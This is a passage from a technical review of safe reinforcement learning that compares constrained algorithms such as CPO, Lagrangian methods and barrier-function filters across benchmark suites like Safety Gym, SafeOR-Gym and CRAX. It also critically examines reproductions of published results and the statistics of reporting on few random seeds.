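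In this test, the front car's speed varied at random, the reward also penalised strong acceleration, and the gap had to stay above 2 m for 40 steps. Peng and colleagues compared SPIL with purely proportional and purely integral penalties, again for requirements of 90% and 99.9%. They report that SPIL met the constraint with the highest return and learned more steadily. The integral method gave terrible results with SPIL's coefficient of 0.6 and needed 18 instead, so the outcome still depended on tuning. *Model-based Chance-Constrained Reinforcement Learning via Separated Proportional-Integral Lagrangian* (2021), a longer version, uses the same equations but cuts off disturbances beyond ±7, which would almost never occur anyway.

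These experiments test whether a finished policy stays within a stated risk limit and how much return it loses by doing so. They don't test safe learning on a road, because both algorithms use the exact equations and thousands of simulated episodes per update, with no limit on how often early policies crash. RL-CBF addresses the case where the model is wrong and safety matters in every training episode.

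### What the other drivers might do

Wang (2022), in *Ensuring Safety of Learning-Based Motion Planners Using Control Barrier Functions*, objects that RL-CBF's car-following scenario is simple and assumes that the other cars' accelerations are known. Cheng and colleagues stated this assumption, which relies on the cars exchanging data by radio. It restricts the result to roads where every nearby car shares its data.

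The gap a car needs depends heavily on what is assumed about the car in front. Suppose a car at 30 m/s is behind one at 25 m/s, and both can brake at 8 m/s². If the front car is known to hold its speed, the rear car needs a gap of 1.6 m to slow to 25 m/s. If the front car might brake to a halt at any moment, the rear car needs (30² − 25²)/(2 × 8) = 17 m, even with no reaction time. A limit of 2 m is therefore realistic only if the front car is known to hold its speed.

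Wang also criticises RL-CBF for assuming that the safe set is given and that it has only one constraint. The first criticism is fair, and Cheng and colleagues concede that they assume a given safe set. The criticism about a single constraint is less fair, because their filter can combine several linear constraints, and the fourth car has to keep its distance from two others.

Wang's own filter uses worst-case braking and adds limits for lanes, speed and steering. Wang tested it on recorded traffic from German motorways and in a traffic simulator, and reports that the learning car caused no accidents and reached its goal as often as a car without the filter. These conditions are more demanding than a single lane with five cars, but the filter still assumes that other drivers obey traffic law, and Wang acknowledges that its bound on how fast a car can cut in from the side isn't formally correct.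 If another driver cuts in illegally and no action satisfies every constraint, the filter stops enforcing the full safe distance to the car behind and restores the other distances as quickly as it can.

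## How the methods compare on benchmark suites

The pendulum and car-following tests have few state variables, and researchers who reuse them often change the physics or the reward. A benchmark suite fixes the tasks, costs and measures so researchers can test many methods under the same conditions. Later suites build on Safety Gym, which Ray and colleagues released at OpenAI in 2019.

### Safety Gym

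Every Safety Gym task puts a simulated robot in an arena. The Point robot turns and drives on a flat plane, Car has two separately driven wheels, and Doggo has four legs with three controls each. The robot has to reach a series of goals, press a series of buttons or push a box to a series of positions. Each of the nine combinations of robot and task has one level without obstacles and two with them, which gives 18 constrained tasks. The layout changes at random at the start of every episode, so the robot can't succeed by memorising a route.

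The obstacles include fragile vases, fixed pillars, moving objects called gremlins, and circles on the ground that the robot must not enter. The cost is 1 for any step with an unsafe interaction and 0 for every other step. Entering the edge of a circle therefore has the same cost as hitting a gremlin, or as doing both in the same step.

Episodes last 1,000 steps and the experiments used a cost budget of 25, so a policy could spend 2.5% of its steps in unsafe states and still count as satisfying the constraint.

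Ray and colleagues measured the final policy's return, its cost per episode, and the cost rate over all of training. A cost rate of 0.025 corresponds to the budget. They ranked any policy that exceeded the budget below every policy that met it. Between two policies that met it, they ranked one higher if it had a higher return or a lower cost rate and was no worse on the other measure.

### CPO against the Lagrangian methods

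Ray and colleagues compared CPO with PPO-Lagrangian, TRPO-Lagrangian and unconstrained PPO and TRPO, using three seeds per task. To average over tasks, they divided each result by that of unconstrained PPO. A violation of 1 means the policy exceeded the budget by as much as unconstrained PPO did.

| Method | Return, all 18 tasks | Violation, all 18 tasks | Return, Doggo tasks | Violation, Doggo tasks |
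|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| TRPO | 1.09 | 1.13 | 0.69 | 1.51 |
| CPO | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.55 | 1.07 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.24 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.33 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.02 |

On a task where PPO has an average cost of 125, which is 100 over budget, a violation of 0.59 would mean a cost of 84, and a violation of 0.02 would mean a cost of 27. CPO's cost rate over training was also more than twice TRPO-Lagrangian's (0.65 of PPO's rate, compared with 0.27). On the Doggo tasks, CPO exceeded the budget by slightly more than PPO, which had no constraint.

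The Safety Gym results contradicted the original CPO experiments, in which CPO held the cost near its limit and the Lagrangian method overshot. Achiam co-wrote both the CPO and Safety Gym papers. OpenAI's announcement of the suite, *Safety Gym* (2019), described the Lagrangian methods as "surprisingly better than CPO". Achiam's next work on the problem was the PID multiplier, developed with Stooke and Abbeel in 2020.

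Ray and colleagues blame approximation errors in CPO and infer that their tasks are harder than those Achiam and colleagues had used to test CPO. They add that the Lagrangian methods enforced the constraint more or less reliably despite their own approximation errors.

The likely reason is that Lagrangian methods adjust their multiplier according to the measured cost. If the cost critic keeps underestimating the effect of an action, the measured cost stays above the budget and the multiplier keeps rising until the policy changes. CPO calculates a new multiplier at each update from the predicted change in cost, so the same prediction error can spoil successive updates.

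*Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) also mentions, as a source of bad CPO updates, inverting the matrix H, which measures how weight changes alter the policy's behaviour. Inverting H can't be the whole explanation, because TRPO-Lagrangian uses the inverse of H too.

The test conditions were also less favourable to CPO than the original ones. Ray and colleagues left out the network that predicted unsafe states, which had given CPO a safety margin. Their batches of 30,000 steps contained only 30 episodes, compared with about 770 to 1,000 for Point-Circle in the original paper. If episode costs have a standard deviation of 40, their average has a standard error of about 7 over 30 episodes and about 1.4 over 800. CPO acts on the full estimated excess at every update, whereas a slowly changing multiplier averages out much of this noise.

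The Lagrangian methods sacrificed return for safety. TRPO-Lagrangian's return was a third of PPO's overall and almost zero with Doggo. Unconstrained PPO learned to walk with Doggo, and the Lagrangian methods learned to avoid obstacles with the simpler robots, but no constrained method learned to do both. Ray and colleagues tuned the settings by hand and warn that the scores don't show the best each type of algorithm can achieve.

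### Newer suites and shared code

Safety Gym depended on a software interface to its physics simulator that lost support after 2021. Gronauer's Bullet-Safety-Gym (2022) offered similar navigation tasks on a different physics engine. In 2023, Ji and colleagues rebuilt Safety Gym as Safety-Gymnasium and added robots, speed-limit tasks, camera-based tasks and tasks for several cooperating agents. They also changed the models of Point and Car to stop them from oscillating too much, so Point Goal scores from Safety Gym and Safety-Gymnasium aren't strictly comparable.

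The same paper introduced SafePO, a library of 16 algorithms that Ji and colleagues tested in 54 environments. Many of the same researchers then built OmniSafe, a larger library with constrained algorithms under a common interface. GUARD allows a more controlled comparison because it pairs TRPO with different safety mechanisms, such as a single multiplier or a multiplier network, so the mechanism is the most likely cause of any difference in results between two versions.

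Shared code has made comparisons easier to repeat. For example, *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) takes all its baselines from the OmniSafe library and tests them on speed-limit tasks, Safety Gym's navigation tasks and Bullet-Safety-Gym. A shared library removes differences between implementations, but any poor default settings affect every paper that uses it.

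### Factories and power grids

*SafeOR-Gym* (Ramanujam, Elyoumi and colleagues, 2025) moved the comparison from robots to industrial planning. In one task, the policy decides hour by hour which of five power generators to run and how much each should produce. It has to meet demand without switching a generator on or off too soon, or changing its output too fast. Other tasks involve managing inventories and grid batteries, maintaining compressors, blending raw materials and scheduling a chemical plant.

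For the deterministic tasks, an optimisation solver can find the best plan that satisfies every constraint. The robot suites lack such a reference, since nobody knows the highest safe return for Doggo. Ramanujam and colleagues count a task as solved to "reasonable optimality" if a policy's reward is within 35% of the solver's and its cost is below 25. At least one algorithm met this standard on five of the eight tasks in the main comparison, but none did on blending or on the two chemical scheduling tasks. A small change in an action in these tasks can switch a production step on or off and make the whole plan infeasible, and gradient methods work badly when reward and cost jump like this.

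Ramanujam and colleagues compared eight algorithms from OmniSafe. A method is Pareto-efficient on a task if no other method has both a higher reward and a lower cost. They then varied the relative weights of reward and cost, and judged the best method to be the efficient one that ranked first over the widest range of weights. CRPO updates the policy to improve reward when the estimated cost is within the limit, and to reduce cost when it isn't.

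| Method | Tasks within budget | Tasks where Pareto-efficient | Tasks where best |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 5 | 7 | 3 |
| CPO | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| FOCOPS | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| CRPO | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| P3O | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| SAC-Lagrangian | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| SAC with PID multiplier | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| DDPG-Lagrangian | 1 | 1 | 0 |

TRPO-Lagrangian had the best trade-off but exceeded the budget on three of the eight tasks. CPO met the budget almost as often, but on seven tasks some other method earned more reward at a lower cost. TRPO-Lagrangian's advantage over CPO in Safety Gym thus also appears on very different problems, with another group's code. The 2019 result is therefore less likely to be due only to Safety Gym's navigation tasks or to poor tuning by Ray and colleagues.

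### Half a billion steps per run

In *CRAX*, Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) presented a suite that runs both the simulator and the learning algorithm on a graphics processor. They estimate that their full set of experiments took two weeks on one processor and would have taken almost a year in Safety-Gymnasium. Each run lasted 500 million steps, 50 times as many as the Point and Car runs in Safety Gym, and most experiments used ten seeds.

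The eight tasks include navigation and walking under a speed limit, and each has three levels of difficulty. In one new task, a humanoid has to crouch under a low ceiling, and in another, a six-legged robot has to walk without using some of its feet. The budget is again 25. A method "wins" a task if it has the highest reward among the methods that stay within budget.

| Method | Wins out of 24 | Within budget out of 24 |
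|---|---|---|
| P3O | 8 | 17 |
| FOCOPS | 6 | 20 |
| CRPO | 3 | 14 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 2 | 23 |
| PPO, no constraint | 2 | 3 |
| PPO with PID multiplier | 1 | 19 |
| PPO with a fixed penalty | 1 | 12 |
| Saute PPO | 1 | 6 |

Saute PPO adds the remaining safety budget to what the policy observes. Tomilin and colleagues didn't test CPO or TRPO-Lagrangian, so their results can't settle the older dispute about those methods. PPO-Lagrangian remains the cautious choice, since in their tests it met the safety budget in all but one case but rarely earned the most reward.

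The two wins for unconstrained PPO show that the constraint doesn't always matter. Even PPO finished within budget on the easiest versions of the low-ceiling task and of a task where a two-legged robot has to step around hazards. Differences between methods there reflect how well they learn to walk rather than how well they handle a constraint.

P3O's rewards also look less attractive when violations during training are counted. Tomilin and colleagues measured how far cost exceeded the budget on average during training, as a fraction of the budget. Of the four methods they compared this way on the easiest level, P3O had the largest excess on all but one task. On the humanoid speed-limit task, its cost averaged more than twice the budget over training, although its final policy met the budget. The PID multiplier produced less excess than the ordinary multiplier on every task where either exceeded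 the budget.

Tomilin and colleagues took this measure from evaluation episodes that they ran at intervals. Ray and colleagues had recommended counting everything the robot does while learning, because separate test episodes can miss accidents during exploration.

In all these results, the policies received joint positions, lidar and similar readings. When they received camera images instead, they earned less reward and had more trouble staying within budget. On five of the eight tasks, no method learned anything useful from images, not even unconstrained PPO.

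### Why the rankings disagree

The table sets four comparisons side by side.

| Comparison | Tasks | Budget | CPO | Lagrangian methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ray and colleagues | navigation | 25 | higher return, far over budget | near budget, low return |
| Ramanujam and colleagues | industrial planning | 25 | within budget on 4 of 8 tasks | TRPO version best overall |
| *SB-TRPO* | navigation and speed limits | 0 | safer on some hard tasks, very low reward | PPO version often collapses |
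| Tomilin and colleagues | navigation, walking, reaching | 25 | not tested | PPO version safest, rarely best |

*SteinGate* (2026), which proposes a competing method, reports that in its experiments PPO-Lagrangian and TRPO-Lagrangian stayed above the cost limit for long periods, and CPO stayed close to the limit or above it. Results for the Lagrangian methods thus range from safest to unsafe, depending on the study.

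The budget accounts for part of this. With a budget of zero, the multiplier can't fall, because no policy has a cost below zero. It rises after every batch that contains a violation, until training gives hardly any weight to reward. This may be why PPO-Lagrangian collapses in the *SB-TRPO* experiments but not in CRAX. When Tomilin and colleagues trained PPO-Lagrangian with budgets of 15, 25 and 35, lowering the budget from 25 to 15 reduced reward much more than raising it from 25 to 35 increased it. A ranking of methods at one budget therefore may not hold at another.

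A cost limit of 25 allows different amounts of unsafe behavior in different suites. In Safety Gym, a cost of 25 means 25 unsafe steps out of 1,000, or 2.5%. Several CRAX tasks assign a higher cost the deeper a robot enters a hazard, so a robot that only grazes hazards can do so for many more steps. In SafeOR-Gym, an episode has 24 steps in the generator task and six in the blending task. If each step cost at most 1, a policy could break a rule at every step and still be under 25. Step costs there can exceed 1 because they add up several penalties, but the limit still doesn't correspond to being unsafe 2.5% of the time.

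Tuning can matter more than the choice of safety mechanism. In a task where the Point robot pushes a box, Tomilin and colleagues lowered PPO's clipping parameter ε, which is unrelated to safety, from 0.3 to 0.1. The rewards of PPO-Lagrangian, its PID version and P3O rose from between 25 and 34 to about 81, and all three overtook FOCOPS. In the same tests, the costs of FOCOPS and the two Lagrangian methods stayed close to the budget for most settings, so their safety was less sensitive to tuning than their reward.

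Training length also affects how the methods rank. P3O learned faster than both Lagrangian methods on five of the eight easiest CRAX tasks, so stopping early would favour it. P3O had the largest violations during training in CRAX but very small ones in the C-TRPO experiments, where it stayed far below the budget. Training length and settings may explain this difference, since the C-TRPO runs lasted only 10 million steps and the strength of P3O's penalty could easily have differed.

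The results for methods that reuse stored data are just as inconsistent. SAC-Lagrangian met the budget on only two of the eight SafeOR-Gym tasks. Ramanujam and colleagues attribute this to the mismatch between old data and the current policy. But Tomilin and colleagues found that it met the budget on all four CRAX tasks they tried it on. On the low-ceiling task, it earned 4,988, compared with 2,719 for PPO-Lagrangian.

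Finally, each comparison combines reward and cost by a different rule. Ramanujam and colleagues scale both to lie between 0 and 1 on each task and calculate

α × reward − (1 − α) × cost

for values of α from 0 to 1. Applying this formula to Safety Gym's averages over 18 tasks, with violation as the cost, makes TRPO-Lagrangian best for α up to 0.49, CPO best from there to 0.57, and unconstrained TRPO best for all higher values. TRPO-Lagrangian would still come first, but a method with no constraint would be a close second. Under Ray and colleagues' own rule, unconstrained TRPO ranks below both Lagrangian methods. Ramanujam and colleagues acknowledge that their scaling can shrink large differences in violations and so favour methods with high rewards.

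Ranking policies by their share of safe episodes can also reverse a ranking by average cost. Suppose one policy is unsafe for 800 steps in one episode out of 40, and another for 10 steps in every episode. Their average costs per episode are 20 and 10, so the second looks safer. But 97.5% of the first policy's episodes have no violations, while all of the second's do. *SB-TRPO* uses the share of episodes without violations, which suits collisions better than an average does.

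The evidence favours TRPO-Lagrangian over CPO when the budget is positive and the designer cares most about meeting it. It doesn't support a general ranking of the newer methods, since P3O and FOCOPS lead in CRAX but not in SafeOR-Gym.

### Classical controllers on the same systems

None of the comparisons above includes a control-barrier-function filter like the one in RL-CBF. Such a filter needs a nominal model, and the navigation suites don't supply one. Safe-control-gym, which Yuan, Hall and colleagues published in 2022, supplies one for smaller systems, such as a pole on a cart and a quadcopter.

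The suite runs classical controllers, learned policies and safety filters on the same simulated systems, and makes the equations of motion available to any method that needs them. Ji and colleagues note that users can also specify constraints and disturb a robot's inputs, state and inertial properties, such as mass.

A classical controller provides a baseline for judging how much learning adds. If a controller that plans ahead with the equations of motion already balances the pole without violating a constraint, a policy that learns to do the same after a million steps adds little. The solver in SafeOR-Gym provides a similar baseline.

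The disturbances let researchers compare how methods cope with a wrong model. The RL-CBF pendulum test covered model error in only one direction. In a shared suite, a researcher can both raise and lower the mass, and give a filter, a predictive controller and a learned policy the same test. Putting one filter behind several policies also helps separate the filter's contribution from the policy's.

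This kind of comparison is fairer to barrier functions than Safety Gym would be, but it doesn't show how they would work on a robot like Doggo, for which a good barrier function is much harder to write.

### Violations that come in clusters

The cost rate doesn't depend on when violations happen. Two training runs of a million steps, each with 25,000 unsafe steps, both have a cost rate of 0.025, even if the unsafe steps are spread evenly in one run and form a single unbroken stretch in the other. That rate matches Safety Gym's budget. Ray and colleagues concede this weakness and agree that a run whose cost swings widely is worse than a steady one with the same rate.

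*Adjustment Speed as a Safety Constraint for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes a measure called PeakRisk, the highest share of unsafe steps in any window of 1,000 consecutive steps. It is 0.025 for a run whose unsafe steps are spread evenly and 1 for a run with 1,000 unsafe steps in a row. Because the paper deals with environments that change abruptly, it also measures the share of unsafe steps in the first 1,000 steps after a change and between 3,000 and 5,000 steps after it. If a floor suddenly becomes slippery, a high first value and a low second one mean that the robot had accidents but adapted. According to the paper, these values are harder to interpret if another change occurs inside either window.

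Belouadah and colleagues measure the share of updates in which the average cost exceeds the budget, how many updates the policy takes to return to safety, and how much reward it keeps during that recovery. For successive costs of 40, 40, 30, 20 and 10 and a budget of 25, the cost exceeds the budget in 60% of updates, and recovery takes three updates. They exclude the first 30% of training when calculating this share. That is reasonable for judging whether a method stabilizes, but on a real machine early violations do as much damage as later ones.

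How long a violation lasts within an episode can depend on its type. *SafeVLA-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for robots that act on camera images and written instructions, reports the longest unbroken run of unsafe steps. When a robot pressed too hard on something, this run typically lasted one to four steps, or 50 to 200 milliseconds. When it pushed a bystanding object out of place, the run typically lasted 42 to 47 steps, or just over two seconds, because the object stayed where it was. Counting unsafe steps would make the displaced object look more than ten times as bad, even if the brief excess force had broken something.

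The severity of constraint violations needs its own measure. *A Unified Benchmark for Dynamic Medical Treatment Reinforcement Learning* (2026) simulates patients whose blood lactate should stay below 4 mmol/L. It reports the time above that limit, the highest value, and the excess added up over time. A patient at 5 mmol/L for four hours and one at 8 mmol/L for one hour have the same total excess, 4 mmol·h/L, though they differ in duration and peak. The benchmark measures all policies on the same time scale, so a policy can't look safer just because it makes fewer decisions.

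A policy can also avoid violations by doing very little. *SafeManip* (2026), a benchmark for robot arms, therefore divides violations by the number of situations in which a safety rule applied, and also reports how much of the task the policy attempted. For example, a rule about carrying a full cup upright never applies if the robot doesn't pick up the cup. The Lagrangian Doggo policies in Safety Gym need the same check, because their returns were close to zero, which makes it hard to attribute their low costs to obstacle avoidance.

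## What happened when others re-ran the experiments

Having someone else run the same method on the same task checks a published result more directly than benchmark rankings, which can't show whether a particular result was right. Others have done this for RL-CBF, LAC and RCPO, and two students have tried CRABS on harder tasks.

### RL-CBF on a narrower pendulum task

In 2020, Hamilton modified Cheng and colleagues' published code and re-ran their pendulum test. Hamilton tested only the DDPG version of RL-CBF, considering it more promising than the TRPO version. The re-run used a narrower safe set, 15 degrees on either side of upright instead of one radian (57 degrees), and Gym's standard motor torque limit of 2 instead of 15.

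Hamilton trained controllers in three ways. Plain DDPG started each episode at a random angle anywhere on the circle. A restricted version of DDPG started each episode within 15 degrees of upright and almost at rest. RL-CBF used the same restricted starts, with its filter set to keep the pendulum within 15 degrees of upright. Hamilton ran each method with three seeds, for 1,000 episodes of 200 steps per seed.

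Each trained controller then had 100 test runs from the restricted starts, with exploration noise off. Hamilton tested RL-CBF both in full and with its policy network alone, without the filter or the second network that predicts past corrections. Each controller either stayed within 15 degrees in every run or left that range in every run. The table gives the average returns.

| Controller | Seed 8 | Seed 1964 | Seed 1754 |
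|---|---|---|---|
| DDPG, started anywhere | −0.5 | −0.5 | −3.0 |
| DDPG, started near upright | −4.7 | −0.5 | −0.6 |
| RL-CBF, complete | −5.4 | −87.0 (unsafe) | −1.4 |
| RL-CBF, policy network alone | −1,695.5 (unsafe) | −1,236.5 (unsafe) | −2.2 |

Both versions of DDPG were safe on all three seeds. The complete RL-CBF controller was safe on two, and its policy network alone on one. The failures were substantial. A pendulum that leaned at exactly the 15-degree limit for all 200 steps would have a return of about −14, so an average return of −87 means the pendulum often went well past the limit. A pendulum that hung straight down throughout would have a return of about −1,970, so the two worst policies must have let the pendulum fall and spend most of the run far from upright.

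RL-CBF did best on seed 1754. If the results follow the order in which Hamilton describes the seeds, this seed came from the original work and Hamilton picked the other two at random. Anyone who tested only seed 1754 would have found RL-CBF safe with or without its filter.

The re-run also suggests that RL-CBF learned fast at least partly because of where its episodes started. The RL-CBF code redraws the starting position until it is inside the safe set. DDPG learned about as fast as RL-CBF once its episodes also started near upright, so the restricted starts may have helped more than the barrier function did. In the original test, a random angle on the circle would fall outside the one-radian limit 68% of the time. If the DDPG baseline started from random angles, most of its episodes violated the limit before the controller did anything.

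### How far the re-run contradicts the original

Hamilton concluded that the claims of Cheng and colleagues were incorrect. That conclusion goes too far, mainly because the original safety claim concerned training, while the re-run tested finished policies. With a limit of 15 degrees, plain DDPG began about 11 out of 12 training episodes outside the safe set. Its perfect test score doesn't measure the damage it would have done while learning, and Hamilton doesn't report training-time violations for any of the methods.

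The test also suited a method with no constraint. The reward is highest when the pendulum stands upright, which is also the safest position, and the motor could hold the pendulum from every starting position in the test, so a controller that had only learned to balance would pass. Luo and Ma designed tasks that reward a policy for going close to the limit, which would have been much harder for plain DDPG.

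The weaker motor also matters, because RL-CBF's safety theorem assumes that the filter can always find a permitted action. With a torque limit of 2, the motor can stop the pendulum at 15 degrees only if it is almost still, so that assumption may not hold, and the failure on seed 1964 doesn't refute the theorem. Hamilton doesn't say whether the filter kept its original nominal model, in which mass and length are 40% too high. If it did, the filter would calculate that holding the pendulum at 15 degrees takes a torque of 2.5, when 1.3 is enough. It would then have to use its slack, at least until the Gaussian process had learned the error.

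This failure counts against the method in practice. On that seed, the complete controller, including the filter, left the safe set in every run, even though other controllers had no trouble from the same starting states. An engineer who used the published code with a weaker motor could get a controller worse than ordinary DDPG.

The poor results of the policy network alone are easier to explain. It was trained with the second network adding to its actions, so its output was never meant to be used by itself. Cheng and colleagues had claimed only that the filter makes no corrections by the end of training. Testing that claim would mean removing only the filter and keeping both networks, which Hamilton didn't do.

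Hamilton also used reachability analysis, which calculates a region containing every state the system could reach from a given set of starting states. For the best policy of each type, this region left the 15-degree range within half a second, and so did simulated runs plotted beside it. But the same policies had stayed within range in all 100 test runs from the same starting states. The results for the three policies were also identical, which led Hamilton to suspect a flaw in the implementation.

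A possible cause is the equation of motion in Hamilton's paper, which adds the angular velocity to the angle at each step without multiplying it by the 0.05-second step length. If the analysis used that equation, full torque would move the pendulum 17 degrees in one step instead of 0.9. This part of the re-run is best ignored.

The paper appears to be an unreviewed course project, because it has a placeholder where the conference name should be and a closing section on what the author learned. Its main results are still worth considering, since Hamilton published the code with instructions for repeating them, but they are not a settled refutation.

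### What three seeds and 100 runs can show

The 100 test runs per controller make the results look more precise than they are. Each controller was either always safe or never safe, so the 300 runs of RL-CBF are in effect only three results. If the 300 runs were independent, a failure rate of one third would have a 95% confidence interval of about 28% to 39%. For one failure in three seeds, the interval is about 1% to 91%.

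The difference between RL-CBF and plain DDPG could easily be chance. If the method made no difference and one of the six policies, three from each method, had to fail, it would be an RL-CBF policy half the time.

Testing on only a few seeds can also make an unreliable method look reliable. If a method fails on a fraction p of seeds, it passes all n seeds in a test with probability (1−p)ⁿ. A method that fails on one seed in five therefore passes a three-seed test 51% of the time.

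| Seeds on which the method fails | Passes 3 seeds | Passes 5 seeds | Passes 10 seeds | Seeds needed for a 95% chance of seeing a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 13% | 3% | 0.1% | 5 |
| 1 in 5 | 51% | 33% | 11% | 14 |
| 1 in 10 | 73% | 59% | 35% | 29 |
| 1 in 20 | 86% | 77% | 60% | 59 |

RL-CBF's three average returns of −5.4, −87.0 and −1.4 have a mean of −31 and a standard deviation of 48. The usual 95% confidence interval for the mean would be −151 to +89, although the best possible return is zero. With so few seeds and one extreme value, listing all three returns is more informative than reporting a mean and interval.

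A single policy also has to be tested many times, because it can be safe in nearly every run and still fail occasionally. If it fails in a fraction q of runs, the probability of seeing no failures in 100 runs is (1−q)¹⁰⁰. This is 5% when q is about 3%, so a policy with no failures in 100 runs could still have a failure rate near 3%. For a machine that repeats its task 1,000 times a day, that would be about 30 failures a day. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 runs without a failure.

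More test runs can't make up for too few training seeds. Even a million runs without a constraint violation by the controller trained from seed 1754 would not show how the controller trained from seed 1964 behaves.

### LAC in a new implementation

For a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, *Stability guarantees for learning based effort control in rigid robotics manipulators*, Staa (2024) planned to use the Lyapunov Actor-Critic (LAC) on a torque-controlled robot arm. While preparing, Staa found that the LAC paper and its published code differed in several places, and the thesis became a reproduction study instead.

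Staa rewrote LAC and SAC in a newer software library and tested them on balancing a pole on a cart, controlling gene networks with three or four genes, and moving a robot arm to a target. The thesis documents the differences between paper and code unusually well.

| Setting | LAC paper | Published code | Effect in Staa's tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strictness of the decrease condition, α₃ | 1.0 | 0.1 | large on the gene networks |
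| Steps of future cost in the critic | 5 | 2 | worse results with 2 |
| Hidden layers of the actor | 256 units each | 64 units each | negligible |
| Learning rate of the multiplier λ | 0.0003 | 0.0001 | not significant |
| Training steps, four-gene network | about 200,000, judging by its graphs | 100,000 | λ needed the longer run |

The simulations differed from their descriptions too. For example, the three-gene simulation ended an episode when the cost went above 100, a rule that the paper doesn't mention and the four-gene simulation didn't have. The code for the robot arm had the wrong sign in its cost, so LAC would have learned to move the arm away from the target. Staa suspects that the wrong sign was left over from another project, because the paper's graphs show a positive cost that falls during training.

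The difference in α₃ is the most important. In these experiments, LAC's critic estimates the total cost over the next few steps. From one step to the next, a five-step total loses the present cost and gains the cost five steps ahead. For an exact critic, requiring the total to fall by α₃ times the present cost therefore means that, on average,

cost five steps ahead ≤ (1 − α₃) × present cost.

Staa strongly suspects that the paper's value of α₃ = 1.0 was a misprint. It requires the cost to fall to zero, which is hardly possible for a noisy gene network that has to follow a moving signal, whereas α₃ = 0.1 requires the cost to fall by only 10% in five steps.

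Staa trained LAC with values of α₃ from 0.1 to 1.5, using five seeds for each. The choice made little difference to the final cost on the pole and the robot arm. On the three-gene network, the average cost was 724 with α₃ = 0.1, 321 with 0.2, and around 135 with higher values. But the settings that followed the signal worst, 0.1 and 0.2, were the only ones that satisfied the decrease condition by the end of training, with λ falling to zero. In a longer run, λ did reach zero after about 200,000 steps, so more training might both satisfy the condition and follow the signal well. Staa found the same pattern with the original code, so a translation error is unlikely to explain it.

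In the main comparison, LAC and SAC performed similarly. LAC did slightly better on the gene networks and the robot arm, and SAC learned faster than expected on the pole. This broadly agrees with the original paper's claim that LAC performs comparably to SAC.

Part of LAC's advantage over SAC may come from unequal settings. In the original experiments, LAC's critic had an extra layer. When Staa gave SAC the same layer, SAC did better on the gene networks but still didn't outperform LAC. LAC also made 80 network updates per 100 steps in the original study, compared with 50 for SAC. Staa planned to equalise these rates only in the later robot experiment, so the reproduction probably had the same difference.

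Staa concludes that the thesis confirmed LAC's stability guarantees, but its experiments don't support that. For lack of time, Staa left out the tests in which the original researchers disturbed the system or changed its parameters. Those tests were the main evidence that LAC's policies recover better than SAC's. The reproduction supports the claims about LAC's learning performance, but the claim about recovery still rests on the original experiments.

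### RCPO with a different learning algorithm

The 2023 ICLR blog post *Adaptive Reward Penalty in Safe Reinforcement Learning* reproduced one experiment from the RCPO paper, in which the two-legged HalfCheetah has to run while keeping its average motor torque below a limit. The post combined RCPO's learned penalty with PPO and trained a policy for one million steps. The policy ran forward within the limit, and the post reports results comparable to the original.

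This is encouraging for the general idea of a learned penalty, but it doesn't test RCPO's theory. The convergence proof relies on separate learning speeds, with λ the slowest. In the reproduction, λ learned faster than the policy, and the policy and critic shared one learning rate. λ had to learn faster because penalties had much less effect than in the original. A fixed λ of 0.1 stopped the original robot from earning any reward, whereas with PPO a λ of 1.0 still gave a reward of about 1,500. ICLR Blogposts suggest that PPO's clipping slows the policy's response to the penalty.

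The code in the post raises another doubt. According to its comment, λ should change in proportion to the measured torque minus the limit, but the code subtracts λ instead of the limit. With that code, λ would settle at the average torque regardless of the limit. If the torque were 0.4 and the limit 0.3, λ would stop rising at 0.4 even though the policy was still over the limit. This mistake may be in the post and not in the experiment. Since the post also doesn't give the number of seeds, it is best read as a demonstration that the approach can work with PPO.

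### CRABS with more state variables

Reviewers of CRABS, Luo and Ma's method for learning a barrier function without violations, mainly criticized its test systems as too simple. In a class project, *Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Chen and Flannery tried the method on two harder systems, a double pendulum on a cart and the one-legged robot Hopper. Each has 11 observed variables, compared with three or four in the original tasks.

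In the first step, ordinary SAC training found a safe starting policy for each system within 500 to 1,000 steps, compared with about 2,000 for a single pole on a cart. But SAC violated the safety limits while learning these policies. The zero violations that Luo and Ma reported apply only to the training that follows, so their result would be less impressive for a machine that has no safe policy yet.

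CRABS then made the policies worse. In the first few attempts, the controllers lost the safe behaviour they had started with and earned very low rewards. The double pendulum sometimes ran off its track or bent past the allowed limit. Hopper almost stopped moving, perhaps because the exploration noise made most jumps look unsafe.

To find the cause, Chen and Flannery compared the predictions of the five networks that model Hopper's motion. The predictions came to agree closely for positions the robot visited and differed more for those it no longer visited. Chen and Flannery infer that the model was probably working and that the problem had another cause. But predictions can agree and still be wrong, and the check varied only two joint angles, with the motors switched off.

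Chen and Flannery completed only a few full runs, had little time to tune the settings, and say they can't tell whether CRABS works on such systems. Their project is weak evidence against the method, though it fits Luo and Ma's own warning that an accurate model is much harder to learn with more state variables. It also shows how much the method depends on correct implementation, because CRABS is meant to prevent all violations and the students saw some almost immediately.

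### How researchers report results

Concern about seeds predates these re-runs. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2018), Henderson, Islam and colleagues trained the same algorithm ten times, changing only the random seed, and found that two groups of five runs could have clearly different average learning curves. Hamilton took the standards for the RL-CBF re-run from that paper.

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) accepted that many researchers can do only a few runs and recommended better ways to summarise them, including confidence intervals, plots of the whole distribution of scores, and the interquartile mean, which leaves out the lowest and highest quarter of the scores. The interquartile mean is a sensible summary of reward because one freak run can't distort it. But it can be badly misleading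 about safety, because if a method fails disastrously on one seed in five, all those failures are among the scores it leaves out.

Five seeds have become common in safe reinforcement learning, up from three in Safety Gym. But a method that fails on 20% of seeds has about a one-in-three chance of showing no failures in a five-seed test. Staa acknowledged that more seeds would have been better but used five because of the computing time.

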